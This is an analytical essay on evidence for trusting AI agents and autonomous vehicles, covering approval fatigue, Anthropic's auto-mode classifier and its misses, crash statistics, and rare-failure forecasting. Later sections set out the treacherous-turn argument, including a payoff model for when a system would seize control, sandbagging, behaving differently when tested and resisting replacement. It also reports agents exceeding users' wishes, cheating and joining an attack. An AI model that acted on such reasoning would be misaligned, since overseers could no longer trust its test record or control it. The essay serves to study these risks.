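The argument that users have approval fatigue often starts from how rarely they refuse permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of requests, and its later announcement, from August 2026, reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Refusals more than halved, from seven in 100 to three, which could mean that users had become less careful, that Claude was making better requests, or that the fussier users had moved to other settings.

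A careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are clicking without reading. Neither figure covers everything the agent does, because by August a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

The experiment with the planted command is better evidence, since everyone should have refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% to 5% as sessions went on. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But about 83% approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had much time to get tired. Many probably didn't recognise the danger or didn't care, since they weren't working on their own projects.

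People do better when they know what to look for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players decide which commands to allow. They missed one threat in three, far fewer than the six in seven missed in Anthropic's result, though the two aren't directly comparable because the players chose to take part and faced different commands. The article also notes that whether a command is dangerous can depend on how someone has set up their computer, which the request doesn't show. Some mistakes would therefore remain even if everybody read every request carefully.

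Anthropic responded in August 2026 by making "auto mode" the default for most individual and small-team customers. In this mode a classifier, which is itself a language model, checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%, including 800 that the tester had approved. The tester refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

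The programmer Simon Willison notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed a case, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the risk as one the user had accepted, for example because the user had approved something similar before. People make a similar mistake when they assume that a system that did well on one task will do well on another.

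Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. All of these comparisons come from Anthropic, which was promoting the new default. But Cursor has also moved towards automatic review, and reports that only about 7% of chats in that mode lead to an interruption.

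Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. In the study of expertise, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Experienced users may therefore be supervising the direction of the work quite well while hardly checking the commands. That is sensible for producing a good program, but it gives little protection against an accident like the one at PocketOS, where the danger was in how the agent carried out a routine task.

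Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The tester experiment supports this argument, but it also casts some doubt on the company's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand, unless the reviewer knows the system well and has few enough requests to read each one properly.

### More use, less stated trust

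Programmers are using AI tools more while trusting them less, so their reliance does not simply follow their trust. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its 2025 survey that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the accuracy of those tools rose from 31% to 46%.

Some of this loss of confidence may be healthy. People who use a tool more see more of its mistakes, and Dietvorst's experiments suggest that this lowers their confidence in it. Unlike his participants, programmers can keep the tool and correct its output, so they have less reason to abandon it. The respondents also change from year to year, and late adopters may have been more sceptical to begin with. Some may use AI because their employer expects it.

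Distrust makes people safer only if they act on it. Vidmar (2026), in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why*, reports that 69% of AI users hand over work they haven't fully verified. This is a second-hand figure from a newsletter, so it deserves less weight than Anthropic's experiment, but it is consistent with that experiment's results.

Answers to a general question about trust also don't show what people trust the tool to do. A programmer who lets an agent write tests but keeps it away from customer data might report distrust, and so might one who is uneasy about the agent but approves whatever it requests. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask about particular tasks and about what people check.

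## How much evidence is enough before a system is trusted with lives?

Someone who has taken 500 uneventful rides in a driverless taxi will probably trust it, much as the heaviest users of Claude Code trust their agent. But 500 rides of five miles total only 2,500 miles, and the United States has about one road death per 92 million miles driven. Those rides would almost certainly have gone just as well if the taxi were a thousand times more dangerous than a human driver.

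Driving is still the best case for working out how much evidence is enough, because companies record the miles driven, and police and insurers record much of the harm.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n trials without a failure, and the trials are independent and alike. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely the run, so we can ask how large p could be before that chance falls to 5%:

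(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, 300 safe trials rule out a failure rate above 1%. Even with no disasters, the Princeton study's 130 attempts at airline tasks could rule out only a disaster rate above about 2.3%.

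For a system that has never failed, the rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not a best guess, and the actual rate may be close to zero.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need

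3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second to about 580 million.

### Why an improvement is harder to show

A company usually wants to show that its cars are safer than human drivers, which can take far more driving. Over 275 million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average and a fleet 20% safer would have 2.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

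Over 11.3 billion miles, the expected numbers are 124 and 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about its square root, or ten, so a gap of 25 is usually large enough to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would need about this much driving to have an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement with 95% confidence. Their fleet of 100 cars would take 518 years to drive that far.

Larger improvements are easier to show. If the cars' death rate were really 80% lower than human drivers', about 580 million miles of driving would give the company a better than 80% chance of showing that the rate is lower.

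Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a company needs only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars' injury rate is no higher. It can therefore learn a lot about injuries long before it learns much about deaths. But it can't assume that a machine that reduces injuries will reduce deaths by as much. A car that avoids nearly every minor bump but occasionally fails to recognise a lorry would have an excellent injury record and a much worse record on deaths.

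The human benchmark also changes. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022. A company measured against that higher rate would need only about 224 million death-free miles, even though its cars would be no safer.

### When the car or the road changes

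The rule of three assumes that every mile tests the same car under the same conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and the company then installs new software. After another 10 million miles without a death, the new software's record alone would rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, nearly 28 times the human rate.

When a program is changed, throwing away all the earlier evidence is usually too harsh, since most of the software may be the same. But it is hard to say how much to keep, because engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. The only way they see to become confident in a repair is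 to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

The same problem arises when driverless cars enter an area where they have little or no record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) considers it from the position of an insurer, who has to price the risk.

Engineers have evidence besides the miles a car has driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its miles. Nobody would build a car without precautions that give some confidence in it before it reaches the road, so the researcher asks how much driving adds to that confidence. This approach is more realistic, but the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving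 depends heavily on the confidence engineers had beforehand.

### Tesla leaves a person in charge

A company can put a system on the road without this much evidence by making a person responsible for catching its mistakes. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steer and brake, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. This let Tesla sell the technology to millions of people years before anyone could have shown that it was safe by itself.

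The weak point is the driver's attention. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finished an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. An attentive driver can usually brake or steer away in that time, so many of these drivers probably weren't watching, as research on automation bias would suggest.

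Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the reminders for drivers to pay attention. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the change had worked. In October 2025, it began investigating reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, even though the driver, who had been using Autopilot, was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

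These cases don't show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla accounts for most US crash reports involving driver assistance, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes that this reflects the size of its fleet more than its risk per mile.

Better software can also improve safety less than it seems. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, which leaves one uncaught mistake per 100,000 miles. The company then improves the software so that it makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and now catches only 90%, there is still one uncaught mistake per 100,000 miles.

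The supervised miles are also a record of the software and the driver together. They can't show how safe the car would be without a driver supervising, unless the company knows what would have happened each time the driver stepped in.

### Uber and Cruise lost permission after one crash

Uber also had a person behind the wheel when one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

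Stopping after a single death can be reasonable, because one failure can be much stronger evidence than one success. Uber's self-driving cars had driven roughly three million miles before the fatal crash. At the death rate for human drivers, the chance of a death in that distance is only about 3%. So the crash gave Arizona good reason to suspect that the cars were more dangerous than ordinary ones, even before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

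In August 2023, California approved a large expansion of the paid robotaxi service run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The cars had no one behind the wheel. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024.

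The first impact was hard to avoid, but the car then moved again and dragged the woman, which exposed a gap in what the software could recognise. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles, and Cruise had failed to make the dragging clear to officials. A regulator gets much of its evidence from the company, so if the company is not candid about one crash, the regulator has reason to doubt its reports about the rest of its driving.

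### Waymo expanded city by city

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began with a small driverless service around Phoenix and later added other cities. Its cars have no one behind the wheel, though they can get help from remote staff. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

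The total is about 271 million miles, close to the 275 million in the RAND report. Waymo has driven more than 90 million of them since the end of 2025, so Kalra and Paddock's assumption of a 100-car fleet is badly out of date. But their central point, that companies could not collect this much evidence before selling the service, still holds. Waymo collected it on public streets, mostly after it had begun carrying passengers.

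The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The researchers, who work for Waymo, divided crashes into 11 types and compared each rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes that injured someone (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types showed a statistically significant increase.

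Waymo's own figures through June 2026 are similar, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or 55 fewer than the benchmark predicted. That works out to about 58 predicted crashes and three actual ones. Three is few enough for luck to matter, but if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is still probably between 85% and 99%.

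Outside researchers have also found improvements. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often across the four cities in the study, although the title of Benzinga's article, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), mentions only three. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

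The overall figure hides large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was higher than the human rate. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, cautions that the Austin sample was small and that records of human crashes are incomplete. The Austin result is therefore weak evidence that Waymo was dangerous there, but a good reason not to assume that a record from Phoenix will hold everywhere.

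Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo's cars being newer could explain part of that difference, so the study also compared them with recent human-driven models. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

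Critics have questioned the comparison with human drivers. Streetsblog USA calls the human safety bar "way too low". The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. A car can beat that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo drives only on city roads it has mapped in advance, so its record is little evidence of how it would drive on a country road in snow.

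### Has Waymo shown that it prevents deaths?

At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's cars in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe. In both crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. With two deaths in 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate in the RAND report. Excluding both deaths would lower the bound to 1.1, almost exactly the human rate, but a fair comparison would then also have to exclude deaths that human drivers didn't cause.

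The miles driven so far don't by themselves prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The large fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, because most fatal crashes among human drivers involve the same speeds and kinds of collision as serious ones. A careful regulator could reasonably let the service continue on that evidence while still tracking deaths.

Crash rates can miss mistakes like one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which reports the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The remote worker made the mistake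 after the software had detected its own uncertainty and requested help.

Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* reports that Waymo claims the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The fast braking probably reduced her injuries. But the comparison assumes the human was driving at the same speed, and a careful driver might have been going slower outside a school with children and double-parked cars around.

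The school bus problem was harder to fix than a single wrong answer. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…* (2026).

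Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents in its recall filing, so they hardly affect its crash rate. But each one put children at risk, and every car in the fleet runs similar software. Like KataGo's trouble with rings, this is a specific weakness in a system that performs very well on average, and the first repair doesn't seem to have fixed it. A regulator who looked only at injuries per mile wouldn't find it until a child was hit.

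### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is less excessive than it may sound. Littlewood and Strigini note that a critical system meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

They calculated how much testing could contribute to confidence in such a system. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

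t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, testers must first observe a billion, which is about 114,000 years. They can run many copies at once, but they still can't do that much realistic testing before the first aircraft flies.

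Finding and repairing faults helps less as testing goes on. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, testers increased the total running time about twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the ones that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

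Other kinds of evidence help, but not enough. If a development method has produced ten highly reliable programs in ten attempts, and we again start from no opinion, the chance that the next one will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance of an unsafe aircraft system. Having separate teams write versions of the same program and comparing the outputs also improves reliability, but less than one would hope, because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. AI agents built on the same model have a similar problem.

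Regulators nevertheless certified aircraft that depend on software. They relied on careful design, documentation and review, because they could not measure a failure rate as low as the one they wanted. *Design for Validation* quotes an official at Britain's aviation regulator admitting that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Airlines have since flown such aircraft for an enormous number of hours with very few disasters caused by software. That record is good evidence that strict engineering works, but regulators did not have it when they certified the aircraft to carry passengers.

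In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still stood by their main argument. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the results depend on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the tester can recognise a wrong output. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what can be proved, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

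They found it most practical to avoid needing such reliable software. British guidance for nuclear plants in the early 1990s did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. If a plant has two shutdown systems that each fail that often, and their failures are independent, both will fail only once in 100 million times. Proving independence is difficult, but probably easier than proving that one complex program almost never fails. Railway's 48-hour delay works on the same principle.

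### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Language models are easier to test than cars or aircraft in one way, because a tester can give a model the same input thousands of times and see how often it responds badly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, used this method to predict failures that hadn't yet appeared in tests.

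An ordinary test records whether a model's answer to each query was acceptable. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability, however small, that each query would produce the bad behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tried more queries.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth worst produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst does so once in 10,000. We can write these probabilities as 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly what one would expect as the worst of 100, so a tenfold increase in queries has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that this pattern continues:

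- worst of 10,000 queries: exponent 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67, or about one harmful answer in 460 attempts
- worst of 100,000 queries: exponent 2.67 × 2/3 ≈ 1.78, or about one in 60

A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no harmful answers. The forecast would still give the developer reason to expect that a wider release will include queries that produce a harmful answer fairly easily.

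The researchers used extreme value theory to fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They tried the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the prediction against the real result.

The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more. A simpler method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The new method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

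It did better at predicting whether a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, with an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers acknowledge that choosing an answer on a written test is very different from acting in the world.

These results are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are much too imprecise to certify a system to anything like aviation's standard. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only for releases up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. They expect the method to extend to larger releases, but they did not study distribution shift, so a new kind of user or a determined attacker could make the forecast wrong.

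Later work has made the measurements more efficient without removing that problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer a copy of a model towards harmful answers, then correct for how much more likely the steering made those answers. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model.

They also show that a single attempt can be misleading. One small open model from Meta answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests on the first try, but after 10,000 tries at each, it had answered 74% of them at least once. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found that they could still use a good sample of known requests to predict the average and worst-case risk for unseen ones, though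 this again depends on the new requests resembling the known ones.

### What driving has that general-purpose AI lacks

People send language models billions of queries a day, so a shortage of trials is not the main problem for a popular chatbot. If a company could establish that a billion answers had caused no serious harm, the rule of three would put the rate of serious harm below about three in a billion.

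A chatbot's record of use can't establish that it is safe, because nobody reliably observes the harm. A car crash leaves damage, and usually a police report or an insurance claim. A person who delays going to hospital after bad advice from a chatbot may never tell anyone, and the company sees a conversation that ended normally. US rules also require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo publishes the miles its vehicles drive, which lets people calculate a crash rate, but AI companies rarely publish comparable usage figures.

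One mile of driving in Phoenix is also fairly similar to another. A chatbot's next query could be about a recipe, a lawsuit or a child's fever, and a billion safe answers about recipes are almost no evidence that its answers about fevers are safe. An average over all its answers would make the system look safe even if it did badly on every medical emergency. Waymo can enter one city at a time and examine its record there, but once a company releases a general-purpose model, users choose the tasks, and some will choose tasks that nobody tested.

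The human benchmark is also harder to find. Governments know roughly how often people crash per mile, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often people give their friends dangerous medical advice or delete a company's database. A company could build such benchmarks for narrow jobs, as the Penda Health study did by comparing clinicians with and without an AI tool. Repeating this for every job people give a chatbot would be slow.

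New language models also arrive quickly. A new model may come with new abilities and get new permissions in the same week, so the old model's record becomes weaker evidence just as the stakes rise. Waymo's software changes too, but the car keeps the same job, and Waymo's engineers can replay old situations to see whether a new version handles them.

Finally, the physical world limits how much harm one car can do. A bad crash may kill several people, but it doesn't cause the next one, and California could take Cruise's driverless cars off its roads with one order. By contrast, OpenAI's agents shared what they had learned, and about 700 of them joined the same attack. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall every copy. Systems like these need a limit on the size of the worst failure as well as a low failure rate.

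The statistics are also valid only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. That is a safe assumption about a car's brakes, but it may not hold for an AI system that can tell when it is being tested.

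## Can good behaviour at low stakes mislead about high stakes?

Employees may behave better when the boss is in the room. Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how a capable enough AI system might do the same, with far worse results. His story runs roughly as follows:

1. People use AI to run trains, cars, robots and weapons. It mostly works, but there are occasional mishaps, such as a driverless lorry crashing into oncoming traffic.
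2. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AI. Some people call for regulation, and others for smarter systems.
3. Developers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents.
4. People conclude: "The smarter the AI, the safer it is."
5. Researchers build a much more general system and test it in a sandbox. It behaves well, and better still as they make it more intelligent.
6. They let it out. It is now strong enough to get what it wants without their cooperation, so it stops cooperating.

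Bostrom calls the last step, in which a real trend towards safety reverses, the treacherous turn. The people in the story have sensible reasons for releasing the system. By then, critics have spent years predicting disasters that didn't happen, and the accident figures contradict their warnings.

A simple model shows how a system's behaviour could change even though its goals don't. Suppose that cooperating is worth 20 to the system, by whatever measure it pursues, while seizing control would be worth 100 if it worked and nothing if it failed. Seizing control pays only if

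chance of success × 100 > 20

which means a chance above 20%. A system with a 1% chance will cooperate in every test, and a stronger one with the same goals and a 30% chance won't.

The model also gives a reason to expect some early attempts. If the developers are about to replace the system, cooperating may be worth only 0.5 to it, and then even a 1% chance of success is worth taking. Bostrom's partial answer is that a system may not mind being replaced if it expects its replacement to have similar goals. It might even break down in a way that reassures the engineers who study it, so that they trust the next system more.

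In another version of the story, the system has nothing to hide at first, so nobody could catch it lying. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

### A harder task, or a system that knows the difference

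Good behaviour on small tasks can be a poor guide to large ones simply because the large ones are different. Epic's sepsis tool, which warns hospitals about a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that the tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis well in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat it, but it couldn't help warn a doctor who hadn't yet noticed the infection.

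In a treacherous turn, the system recognises that the stakes have changed and acts differently as a result, whereas the sepsis tool did not detect that it had moved from a test to a hospital. Only a treacherous turn requires a strategic AI, meaning one that can plan around how people will respond. The accidents at Replit, PocketOS and Waymo can all be explained without one.

More realistic tests help against both problems, but not equally. If low-stakes and high-stakes tasks differ by accident, every improvement in realism makes the test a better guide for any system. But a test of a strategic system has to be realistic enough to fool that system, so a test that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's.

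A strategic system would also choose when to fail. In what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions can't matter much, so there is no good moment for a treacherous turn. Where one decision can do enormous damage, an ordinary system will get it wrong at some rate, but a treacherous system could get thousands of small decisions right and deliberately get that one wrong.

### Is it easier to have good values than to fake them?

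A system that only pretended to share people's values would have to keep up the pretence all the time. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel proposes the Value Learning Thesis, which holds that a system brought up on human values will probably adopt them sincerely. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he says that people must teach the system consistently, through real interactions, while its intelligence grows to the human level. The system must also have little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask.

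His main reason is that human values consist of many judgements that depend on one another, so faking them all would take more work than having them. A person who tells many lies has to keep track of them. People who live in a foreign culture for years often end up sincerely adopting it, perhaps because that is easier than acting.

Suppose a system has correctly moved blocks, turned off lights and discussed the wording of a sonnet. If it then responded to "maximize human happiness" by wiring everyone's brains to a drug drip, it would be ignoring everything it knew about what people mean. Richard Loosemore, a researcher who partly inspired Goertzel, thinks that a system so careless about meaning would have failed much earlier tests.

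That is a good argument against a system that misunderstands its instructions. But Bostrom's electrode system understands what its sponsor would have wanted and has a different goal. A system like this can pass every test of whether it understands people's wishes without caring about them.

Goertzel's own argument is harder to answer, but it has a gap, because a pretender needn't fake a whole set of values from moment to moment. It could learn in detail what people approve of, act on that nearly all the time and depart from it only when a rare opportunity came up. The extra work would be recognising the opportunity, and many current models reason at length before they act, so they may well have computing power to spare for that. Goertzel describes the thesis as "far from definitively proven" and allows that it may hold for some designs and not others.

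He usefully predicts that bad values would tend to show early. A system moving from honesty to perfect deception would presumably pass through a clumsy stage in which people catch it. Bostrom accepts that there may be a moment when a system first thinks of deceiving people, but thinks it could then quickly hide that it had the thought. Much of the disagreement is about how long the clumsy stage lasts. OpenAI's agents discussed their cheating on a message board that investigators could later read, so some of today's systems are evidently still in that stage.

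Even sincere values might not last. Goertzel expects a system that keeps improving itself to end up with values very unlike today's, even if it checks every change against the values it has at the time. Changes that each seem acceptable when made could add up to values that would seem outrageous by the standards of a much earlier version. This is a reason not to rely on that earlier version's record, though the drift doesn't worry Goertzel, because he expects people who upgraded their own brains to change in much the same way.

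### How much should a clean record count?

If a dangerous system would behave well while it waits, a good record seems to fit a dangerous system as well as a safe one. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's version of this argument with a reply in the philosophy of religion. Critics of religion argue that some suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably doesn't serve one, and a good God wouldn't allow it. "Sceptical theists" reply that God may have reasons that people are too limited to see. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that an AI is safe because it seems safe, since a superior intelligence could hide the danger.

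If nobody can tell whether suffering serves some greater good, as the religious version holds, it isn't clear why anyone should rescue an injured child. Danaher sees a similar problem with Bostrom's suggestion that an AI system might deliberately fail difficult tests to seem weaker than it is. If so, Danaher asks how anyone can know that Watson wasn't already hiding its abilities and waiting to use them when it went into hospitals.

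Danaher suggests two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd, like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises prove nothing. The other is that Bostrom is right, and that people should be much more frightened than even Bostrom is and stop AI research at once. In a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher guesses that Bostrom would give weight to a large amount of favourable evidence, but notes that Bostrom doesn't say so in the chapter.

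How much weight a clean record deserves depends on how often a dangerous system would slip up. Suppose developers start with a 10% suspicion that their system is dangerous, and it then passes 100 tests that a safe system would always pass. If c is the chance that a dangerous system would pass all 100, then

suspicion after the tests = 0.1c / (0.1c + 0.9)

A dangerous system that doesn't try to hide might have a 5% chance of failing each test. Then c is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and the suspicion falls below 0.1%. If the system instead recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, it fails only 1% of tests overall, c is about 0.37, and the suspicion falls only to about 4%. If it recognises every test, c is 1 and the suspicion stays at 10% however many tests it passes.

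A clean test record is worthless as evidence only if the system recognises every test and behaves well because of it. If it recognises four tests in five, developers need 500 tests to get the reassurance that 100 would give if it recognised none. This calls for much more testing, but past behaviour still counts as evidence.

Danaher's example of Watson is also weak, because Watson ranked answers to questions and had no means of noticing a tester or making a plan. The suspicion makes sense only for systems that can do both. Developers can test for those abilities, and a system could reliably hide them only if it was already good at hiding when it acquired them.

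### Do accidents teach people in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that stories like Bostrom's misrepresent how organisations adopt technology. A system has to prove itself on less important work before anyone lets it make important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of a factory.

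They also expect this to take a long time where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero could teach itself games in a few hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe enough to allow the next. Regulators learn too. They introduced new circuit breakers after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

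Narayanan and Kapoor see deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. Developers already test for deception, can use AI to help detect it, and can examine the inside of a system in a way that nobody can examine a person. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by acting against its users' intentions, a speculative risk, because the true risk may be zero and more research could settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison helps up to a point, but an AI, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it is being observed.

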